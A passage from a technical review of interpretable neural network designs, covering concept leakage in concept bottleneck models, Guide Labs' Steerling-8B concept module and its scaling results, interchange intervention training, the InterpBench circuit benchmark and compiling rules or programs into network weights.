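$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j (z_j-t_j)^2,\qquad t_j=\pm3$$

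where $\gamma$ sets its strength. If one image with a bone spur gives 3.4 and another gives 2.6, the difference must reflect something other than the spur's presence, and the penalty pushes both towards 3. They also add random noise to each unit, which hides small differences that remain.

To test this, the researchers left some features out of the concept list. They then measured what share of the uncertainty about those features was removed by the concept layer, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The "shapes" task is to identify an object's shape in simple 3D scenes, and its listed concepts give little information about the answer.

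| Model | Leakage, shapes | Accuracy, shapes | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Energy-based | 47.1% | 100% | 4.5% | 77.1% |
| Rounded concepts, predicted in sequence | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| New penalty, weak | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
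| New penalty, medium | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| New penalty, strong | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The energy-based model had the highest leakage on this test because the test covers the whole layer, not only the concept scores. For the rounded model, the test is run on the units' values before rounding, which can still hold unrelated information that never reaches the label predictor.

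The weak penalty removed most of the information about the scenes' colours. But the model still identified every shape, which it could not have done from the listed concepts alone, so information about shape must still have leaked. Stronger penalties stopped that leak, but accuracy fell to about 30%. On birds, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the changes in leakage were within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, even the strong penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The remedy therefore works best on simple images, and how much it lowers accuracy depends on how much the concept list leaves out.

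### The case for leaving some leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are almost never complete in practice. Labels are expensive, and nobody can name in advance everything that will matter for a task. If the list lacks "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Removing the leaks prevents such a model from using information missing from the list, but leaves its explanation incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to choose the less accurate of two models whose explanations are equally incomplete.

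The argument applies only to what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions. The representation must hold the relevant information that the list lacks, and the information about each listed concept must be in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for wrong answers given when every listed concept has its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}}=L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)$$

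The model then has to use the corrected concepts, and can use leaked information only to supplement them.

In the main experiment, the models had only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units and the new loss identified 73.3%, predicted the 22 attributes about as well, and improved with corrections. It also seemed to use the attributes in much the same way as the independently trained model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 units on average, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the new loss, the lists shared only 2.0 units.

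This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence of how the model reaches its answers, since 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled units matter a great deal.

Leaked information may also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In the robot experiments, 40% of the test robots had types of feet that were absent from training and that the concept list could not describe. The concept-embedding model's layer still contained the missing information, since a probe trained on these robots could tell pointed from flat feet 99% of the time. But probes trained on familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time, and the model itself made little use of the information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can cause trouble when conditions change and can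 help a model exploit misleading patterns, but regards the second problem as a general one for neural networks.

If we accept this defence, the bottleneck loses part of its purpose. The 22 units can still do their assigned jobs, in that correcting them changes the answer appropriately, but the other 500 have no assigned function, so the designer can no longer claim that the answer depends only on named concepts. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, or how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If that information leaks in, the recommendations may improve, and a doctor may still be able to correct the grade. But the doctor cannot tell from the concepts whether a recommendation is based on the cancer having spread,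 and has no way to correct that information if it is wrong.

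## Concept bottlenecks in language models

Language models produce text on nearly every subject, so a strict bottleneck with a fixed list of concepts would prevent them from producing much ordinary text. Designers have therefore either let training choose the concepts or added a second channel for information the list leaves out.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews three early designs. Backpack models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors" and predict the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. Codebook features, tested mostly on small models, replace each internal state with a few vectors from a learned list. In both designs, training determines what each vector stands for. CB-LLM has named concepts and an unlabelled channel, and uses adversarial training to remove information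 about the concepts from that channel. Its concept lists were short, and those for news stories consisted of categories such as sport and business.

Guide Labs has tried named concepts on a much larger scale. In February 2026, the company released the weights of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model.

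### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B's transformer has 32 layers. For each position in the text, the last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state $h$. An ordinary model multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get a score for every possible token. Steerling's concept module first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

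Here $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly known concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is that concept's embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. If token $y$ has output weights $W_y$, its score is

$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $h=(2,1)$, and the token "lease" has output weights $(2,1)$, so its score is $2\times2+1\times1=5$. One known concept, tenancy law, has embedding $(2,0)$ and activation 0.75. Another, cookery, has embedding $(0,2)$ and activation 0.1. A single unknown concept has embedding $(1,1)$ and activation 0.4.

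| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to "lease" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | (1.5, 0) | 3.0 |
| Cookery | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Unknown concept | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| Residual | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5.0 |

Setting tenancy law to zero and holding the other parts fixed lowers the score from 5 to 2, exactly as the table predicts.

However, the sum would be just as exact if the module gave the concepts the wrong activations. If the two activations were swapped, so that tenancy law got 0.1 and cookery got 0.75, the known concepts would contribute 1.9 and the unknown one would still contribute 1.2. The residual would become $(1.4,-0.9)$ and contribute 1.9, which keeps the total at 5. The residual makes up for any mistake, so an exact sum is no evidence that the activations represent their assigned concepts.

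*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, which forced every prediction through the known and unknown concepts. But when Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, training without the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual but randomly dropped part of it during training, 10% at first and 30% later, to reduce the model's reliance on it. This seems to have helped, since removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

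### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they built one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically a few sentences long, and had a 24-billion-parameter language model tag each chunk with phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, nearly all of them topics, along with about 80 tones and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment.

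They then trained a smaller model to apply these labels to all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Its labels are noisy. On new chunks, a language model judge rated them 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is only weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of these concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing their source. The language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

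### The four losses

The first loss trains Steerling to predict text. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens. It generates text by filling in one block of 64 hidden tokens after another.

The second loss trains the known concepts. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the program computes the probability that it appears at least once:

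$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is $1-0.9\times0.9\times0.2$, or about 0.84. The loss compares this with the label. A high activation at any one token is enough to match a positive label, so the loss doesn't determine the concept's exact position.

The other two losses train the unknown concepts without changing the transformer. One trains them to reconstruct what remains of $h$ after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. The other penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, to stop the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones.

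As in other jointly trained bottlenecks, the text-prediction loss encourages concept leakage. To limit this, the model's predictions of known concepts were often replaced with the labels during training. This happened every time at the start of pretraining and half the time by the middle, and was phased out during a final 150 billion tokens of "mid-training". Koh and colleagues' independent training used true concepts throughout, but a language model has to learn to work from its own predictions because nobody supplies labels when it is in use.

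In a smaller trial, this substitution affected how well the learned concepts matched their names. The researchers listed the tokens that each concept's embedding favoured most, and a language model rated how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when training kept using the labels half the time, but 2.6 when that share fell to zero early. The trained model predicted text about equally well either way. A good match doesn't rule out leakage, though, and none of the paper's four main interpretability metrics measures leakage directly.

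### Does the cost grow with size?

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each compute budget $C$, they estimated the lowest loss any model size could reach, then fitted the curve $aC^{\alpha}$ to these estimates. A more negative $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster as compute increases. They used a second formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

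| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ | Remaining loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the loss it adds does not grow with scale. But a fixed shift in an exponent changes the ratio of the two models' losses as compute increases. With exponents of −0.060 for the ordinary model and −0.070 for the concept model, the concept model's loss would fall by about 4.5% relative to the ordinary model's with every hundredfold increase in compute, and would eventually be lower.

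The steepness of the concept models' loss curve is probably an artefact of the fixed concept list, as Madsen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The smallest transformer in the study has 9 million parameters, while its concept module has 74 million. This mismatch raises the loss of the smallest concept models and matters less as the transformer grows, which makes the curve steeper. The effect could obscure a real increase in loss that grows slowly with model size. The wide intervals for the remaining loss also make long-range predictions uncertain.

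The study compares ordinary and concept models directly over only about a factor of ten in compute, although the paper describes it as covering three orders of magnitude. The ordinary models used between $6\times10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and the concept models between $10^{19}$ and $3\times10^{20}$. Steerling-8B used $7.6\times10^{22}$, roughly 250 times as many as the largest of these runs, and has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same data.

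The small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The second formula, which accounts for parameters and training tokens separately, gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That difference of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) means perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. Extending the simple curve gave 2.25, which was much less accurate. These predictions are useful for planning a larger concept model, but they don't show how well an ordinary model of Steerling's size would have done.

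The claim that the concept module adds relatively few parameters is better supported. If the list of concepts is fixed, the module grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the transformer grows roughly with the square of the width times the number of layers. The module's share of the parameters falls to about 4% at 8 billion parameters and would be below 1% in the largest models. But Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a longer list would add more parameters.

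### Benchmarks against other models

Before instruction-tuning, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged 57.8%. Their individual averages ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. Madsen and colleagues estimate that these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling.

The gap was wider after instruction-tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concept module, because the models also differ in data, compute and training methods. Some of Steerling's problems had other causes. Its score on the general exam MMLU peaked midway through pretraining and then fell by about a quarter, which the researchers attribute to hiding too many tokens late in training. Mid-training, which hid fewer tokens and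 used a better mix of data, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

### How much goes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves with scale. One of their measures, concept contribution, is the sum of the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts, divided by the total for all three parts. In the "lease" example it is $(3.2+1.2)/5=0.88$, almost the same as Steerling's average of 0.876 after mid-training.

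The measure would also be 0.88 if the known concepts contributed 0.4 and the unknown ones 4.0. It therefore measures how little the model uses the residual, but not how much it uses the known concepts. The unknown concepts can be meaningful, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. But the model learned these concepts during training, and people had to work out afterwards what they meant, as with the neurons in a weight-sparse model.

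The evidence for a cleaner separation between known and unknown concepts is mixed. The researchers predicted a correlation penalty of 2.16 for Steerling by extrapolating from the small models' compute alone, and the actual value was 1.55, where lower is better. But a more detailed fit, which used parameters and training tokens separately, had predicted 0.62, so the result was worse than that fit predicted. The separation also weakened with further training. The penalty rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell to 1.55 with mid-training, and rose again to 2.86 with instruction-tuning, even though it was still part of the training loss.

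### Steering the model

If an embedding represents its named concept, adding it to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for writing quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

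For comparison, Madsen and colleagues added a simpler method, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. They used 72 concepts and combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
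| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. After pretraining, about a third of the rarer concepts did not activate at any steering strength. The researchers think this happened because no concept had been added to the model's hidden states during training. They therefore added four short training phases on text with labels for individual tokens, which taught the model to activate the added concept and favour words typical of it. In a shorter trial, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 with little effect on benchmarks.

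Removing a concept also has side effects. Embeddings raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others, so subtracting an embedding can promote unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. They now subtract only the positive contributions:

$$\ell_v\to\ell_v-s\,\max(0,\,W_v\cdot e_c)$$

where $e_c$ is the concept's embedding scaled to length 1 and $s$ is the strength of the suppression. This works better as a control, but it is no longer the same as deleting the concept's term from the sum.

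### Objections from outside

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *Steerling-8B*, a short post about the release, that training concept activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The steering results are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since changing the concepts changes the text. But steering pushes a concept well beyond its normal level, so it doesn't show how much the concept matters in ordinary use. The residual can also hide errors in the module's explanation of a prediction.

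Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, favours building concepts into language models but points out that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model encodes a concept or merely has a feature that correlates with it. Shani suggests testing whether concepts survive changes such as different random starting weights. Steerling's fixed list guarantees that concept names stay the same across training runs, but not that each concept's embedding has the same function. Shani also warns that fixing concepts too early may erase distinctions that a model would otherwise learn.

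A more basic limit is that the module reads the hidden state only after all 32 layers have run, and nothing assigns subtasks to the attention heads or neurons in those layers. The module may show that the concept of tenancy law raised the score of "lease", but not how the model worked out whether a tenant was entitled to a refund. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to make every neuron or head understandable. Weight-sparse models expose more of these intermediate steps but need far more compute. Steerling's labels also came from tagging passages of text, so they mostly describe what a passage is about. To check a particular step in the model's reasoning, an auditor would need a component trained to hold the result of that step.

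## Training a network to match a causal diagram

Geiger and colleagues found a way to train a component to hold the result of a particular step in a computation. The designer draws a causal diagram of the computation's intermediate variables and what each depends on, then assigns each variable to a component. The training program performs interchange interventions, copying a component's value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and corrects the network whenever its output differs from what the diagram predicts.

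This method, called interchange intervention training, lets the component encode its variable in any way, as long as replacing the component's value has the right effect on the answer. A concept bottleneck instead trains each unit towards a labelled value.

### The loss

The earlier test compared $N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a)$, the network's output on input $a$ with component $L$ set to its value on $a'$, with the diagram's output, $C^{S\leftarrow a'}(a)$. The loss adds up the differences between the two over pairs of inputs:

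$$L_{\text{IIT}}=\sum_{a,\,a'}\mathrm{Loss}\big(N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a),\;C^{S\leftarrow a'}(a)\big)$$

In the earlier x+y+z example, with the first unit assigned to x+y, swapping in that unit's value from (4,5,6) should change the answer for (1,2,3) from 6 to 12. Network B gives 12, so its squared error is 0 and training on this pair leaves its weights unchanged. Network A still gives 6, so its squared error is 36.

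Training would repair network A, whose output is $w_1u_1+w_2u_2+w_3u_3$. The units $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ hold x+y, x+y+z and z, and the weights start at (0,1,0). Averaged over all pairs of inputs, the first update raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount. If the units stay fixed, the loss reaches zero only when the weights are (1,0,1), as in network B.

In a deeper network, the units would change too. From the swapped component, the gradient continues back into the source run, where the value came from. It also flows through the rest of the base run, so both inputs affect the updates to the weights before the component.

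### What a loss of zero guarantees

No term in the loss can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. The network and the diagram then agree after every swap in the sum. If the sum covers every ordered pair of possible inputs, the diagram is what Geiger and colleagues call a causal abstraction of the network, and the component plays the role assigned to it. These pairs include those whose base and source are the same. Swapping changes nothing there, so the network must also give the right answer for every input when no swap is made.

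If researchers can train on only a sample of the pairs, a loss of zero proves nothing about the rest. The guarantee also covers only one variable at a time, so it does not apply when two components are swapped at once.

A network can match the diagram before its loss reaches zero. The small AND network described earlier gave the wrong answer on 6 of 32 swaps. One training update corrected all six, although some loss remained.

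### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first trained an image network on a pointer task. Each image contains four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The training images excluded certain digits from certain positions, such as 1, 2 or 3 from the top right, and the test used the missing combinations.

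The researchers assigned each digit to one quarter of an early layer. They compared their method with two others that used the same diagram. One trained the network so that a simple classifier could read each digit from its assigned quarter. The other created new training images by swapping quarters of existing ones.

| Training | Correct answers | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
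| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Digits readable from each quarter | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| New images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and readable digits | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange training, same-position swaps only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Making the digits readable was not enough to make the network use them as the diagram required. The last row shows that interchange training also failed unless the researchers swapped values between positions, for example by moving the network's representation of a 2 from the bottom left to the top right. These swaps in effect gave the network the combinations missing from its training images. Swapping the images themselves worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra combinations.

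The two methods differed more clearly on a language task. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences and assigned one location to the relation between their verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". With interchange training, the network was almost perfect on both the task and interchange interventions, provided the assigned location was in layer 6 or later. When trained instead on new sentences made by swapping phrases, the network also answered perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy remained very low because it had learned the task without putting the intermediate result in the assigned location.

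Results were weaker in a third task, where a network had to follow commands to reach an object in a grid. When the object had a new combination of size and shape, accuracy rose from 41.7% with ordinary training to 65.7% with interchange training, and to 74.8% when the researchers also made the variables readable. When the object lay in a direction never used in training, the three accuracies were 0%, 0.3% and 14.7%. The best of these networks matched the diagram on only 11.8% of swaps in that test.

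### Using a larger network as the diagram

Nobody has a diagram for most of what a language model does, so Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) used a larger network instead in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". They paired the student's layers with the teacher's, swapped internal values in the same way in both, and trained the student to match the teacher's altered predictions. For example, they might run both models on "I ate some ___" with some internal values taken from a run on "The water ___ solid".

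The teacher was a 12-layer BERT model, and the students had six or three layers. The table shows averages over 15 runs for the six-layer student.

| Measure | Ordinary distillation | With swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.69 | 13.45 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Question answering, exact matches | 70.2 | 71.9 |
| Recognising names (F1) | 92.1 | 92.4 |

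Pairing more of the layers generally lowered perplexity further. Both students trained on the same text, but the one trained with swaps used more computation, because each swap requires additional runs of the teacher and the student. The student also learns to copy the effects of the teacher's layers rather than to carry out named subtasks, so an auditor who doesn't know what the teacher's layers do won't know what the student's layers do.

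### Swapping the parts that have no job

Interchange training swaps only the components in the diagram, so other parts of the network can still affect the answer. Suppose network C is network B with two spare units, one holding x and the other −x, and it outputs the sum of x+y, z and both spares. Because the spares cancel out, C gives the right answer on every input and passes every swap of the units assigned to x+y and z. But if the spare holding x takes its value from (4,5,6) while the network runs on (1,2,3), the output is 3+3+4−1=9 instead of 6.

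Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, closed this gap with a strict form of the training. It adds a second loss for every unassigned part $U$:

$$L_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{a,\,a'}\mathrm{Loss}\big(N^{U\leftarrow a'}(a),\;y_a\big)$$

where $y_a$ is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping an unassigned part must leave the answer unchanged, so network C now has a squared error of 9 on this pair. Network B passes because nothing uses its second unit, the only one without a job.

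Swapping parts one at a time can still miss backups, such as a unit that takes over only when another changes. In later models, Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped unassigned parts together, choosing each with 50% probability.

The strict loss also requires a more complete diagram. With the original method, a designer could assign a component only to x+y and let the network handle z in any way. Under the strict loss, z needs an assigned component too, because swapping an unassigned unit that held z would change the answer.

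### Eighty-six transformers with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build a benchmark for algorithms that search for circuits. These algorithms are hard to evaluate on ordinary networks because nobody knows the correct circuit. The benchmark has 86 small transformers. The diagrams for 85 of them came from short programs that the tool Tracr had converted into transformer weights. The tasks include reversing a sequence, removing repeated tokens and detecting spam from keywords. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

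The researchers trained the 16 main models until they scored 100% on held-out inputs for both kinds of swap. Most of the later models scored between 99.6% and 100%. Swapping parts outside the circuit almost never changed the answer when models were trained with the strict loss, but often did when the researchers retrained on the 16 tasks without it. With the strict loss, the worst result for any single part was that swapping it changed 9% of answers.

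The remaining model chooses a sentence's indirect object. After "Anna and Ben went home, and Ben gave the keys to", it should predict "Anna". Its diagram is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small:

1. One attention head finds the position of any repeated word, here "Ben".
2. A second head passes this on as a name to avoid.
3. A third raises the scores of all the names except that one.

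Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer of a six-layer transformer. In the trained model, swapping a part of the circuit changed between 48% and 100% of answers. In GPT-2 small, swapping a part of the original circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it. These averages exclude one MLP whose role is unclear. The trained model therefore has a much cleaner division of labour than GPT-2 small, the model it imitates.

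Its weights are more realistic in size. For one task, the researchers compared the distribution of weights in one matrix with that of an ordinarily trained transformer, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The difference was 0.16 for strict training, 0.12 for interchange training without the strict loss, and 6.87 for the Tracr model, whose weights are mostly zero. However, two networks with similar distributions of weights can still have those weights in quite different arrangements. The strict models also had unusually small gradients, which may have caused errors in the results of some circuit-finding programs.

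The circuits passed both tests but did not always work alone. When the researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average value at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, 0% and 53% of outputs were within 0.05 of the right value. Zeroing individual parts outside the circuit also had large effects in a few models. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that these ablations can put a network into states it never normally reaches. The strict loss allows unassigned parts to make a constant contribution, which zeroing removes.

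Strict training also doesn't always succeed. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more Tracr programs and kept only the eight models that passed their checks.

### Predicting blood sugar

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew exactly how to solve the task. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried the method on a medical problem. Their diagram came from a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for some preclinical tests. They built a network with 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's variables, such as the glucose in the stomach or the insulin in the liver, and connected the modules in the same way as the variables.

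The simulator contains feedback loops, which the diagram could not include, so the researchers removed the terms that created them. The table shows the average error, in milligrams per decilitre, on 30 simulated patients.

| Time after breakfast | Ordinary training | Interchange training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| 45 minutes | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| 60 minutes | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| 120 minutes | 19.4 | 19.0 |

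Interchange training did better each time, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The networks were also predicting the output of the simplified simulator, which behaves less like a real patient. With the full simulator, interchange training again improved the same network at all four times, but it made a version with half as many units per module worse at three of them. The best network trained on the full simulator had larger errors than the best published models, although those were tested on different and sometimes much smaller groups of patients.

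### What the designer has to supply

Esponera and Cinà warn that the training will make a network follow a mistaken diagram as readily as a correct one. A high interchange intervention accuracy therefore shows only that the network follows the diagram, which could still be wrong about diabetes.

The diagram must also produce an answer after any swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that existing methods require the whole algorithm to be written as a runnable program. This is easy for addition but much harder for deciding whether a tenant is entitled to a refund, because the designer would need rules that give the right answer for any mixture of two cases.

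The designer then has to decide where in the network to put each variable. In the pointer task, the method worked only when each assigned quarter lay directly above its digit in the image, and it was ineffective in layers close to the output. In the grid task, performance depended substantially on the choice of components.

Training also requires suitable pairs of inputs, because many swaps leave the answer unchanged and the network learns little from them. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues paired each of 50,000 base examples with 20 sources and tried to have half of those sources change the answer. The way they formed pairs also affected the results in the grid task.

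Finally, each pair requires more computation than an ordinary example, which needs only one run of the network. The network runs once on the source and once on the base with the source's value swapped in. Strict training adds at least two more runs on the base, one with an unassigned part swapped and one with no swap, for a total of at least four.

### Use in language models

The *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) can now set up interchange training for GPT-2 in a few lines of code, though its paper leaves efficient use on larger models to future work. Other papers use the method for narrower purposes. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to teach language models about the letters inside their tokens, and *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to make written explanations follow a classifier's internal decisions.

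But nobody appears to have used it to assign named subtasks to the components of a large general-purpose language model. Research on such models usually leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a variable already in the model, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does for addition in Llama, Meta's family of language models.

In the closest attempt, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models, including ones with about 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, to report one of their own internal values, such as a neuron's activation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote the activation, the reports often did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other clues.

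Tang and colleagues then overwrote the activation with random numbers during training and taught the models to report those numbers. The reports followed the new values much better, stayed at least as accurate on normal text, and held up better on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. Unlike in interchange training, the new values were random rather than taken from a second input. The correct answer after each change was the new value itself, so the researchers needed neither paired inputs nor a diagram of a complicated task. However, the ability did not transfer to neurons or layers not covered in training.

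## Compiling programs into weights and training further

Interchange training pushes a component towards the designer's function, but a designer can also write the function directly into the weights, as a compiler turns source code into machine code. The network then follows the program exactly from the start. Nobody appears to have compiled a program into a transformer, continued ordinary training, and then checked whether each variable was still stored where the compiler had put it. The closest experiments suggest that further training tends to keep the network's answers correct but change how it stores or computes them.

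### Rules as a starting point

The idea is older than transformers. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), Towell and Shavlik turned an expert's if-then rules into a small network and trained it on examples. Each fact in the rules became an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit, and each final conclusion an output unit.

Take the rule "if B, C and D are true, then A is true". A unit's activation in these networks is

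$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{input}-\text{bias})}}$$

The unit for A has a bias of 10 and connections of weight 4 from each of B, C and D. When all three are true, the input is 12 and the activation is 0.88, but when only two are true, the input falls to 8 and the activation to 0.12.

Towell and Shavlik expected the rules to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they added input units for facts the rules didn't mention and connected every unit to all those in the next level. The extra connections started with weights near zero. Backpropagation could then strengthen them or weaken the connections that came from the rules. On two DNA analysis problems, the trained networks did better on new examples than many other learning systems, and the rules helped even when they contained significant errors.

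In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted the corrected rules from the network by assuming that training does not significantly change what each unit means. If the unit for A still stands for A, its new weights can be translated into a new rule for A. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), they report that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and that people could understand them, which fits this assumption. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also extracted rules for new features that the networks had learned. But accurate rules are only indirect evidence that units kept their meanings, because a rule can predict the right answer even if one of its intermediate terms no longer matches its name.

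### Programs that training can rewrite

In *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) compiled whole programs, including loops, so that training could change a general program to run faster on a particular kind of data.

The system works like a simple computer, with a memory and a few registers that each hold a number. The learnable part is mostly four matrices, which determine the instruction each line of the program runs, the two registers it reads, and the register it writes to. For example, the line "subtract 1 from register 5" becomes a row that gives the subtraction instruction a probability of 1 and rows that give register 5 a probability of 1. A program compiled this way runs exactly as written.

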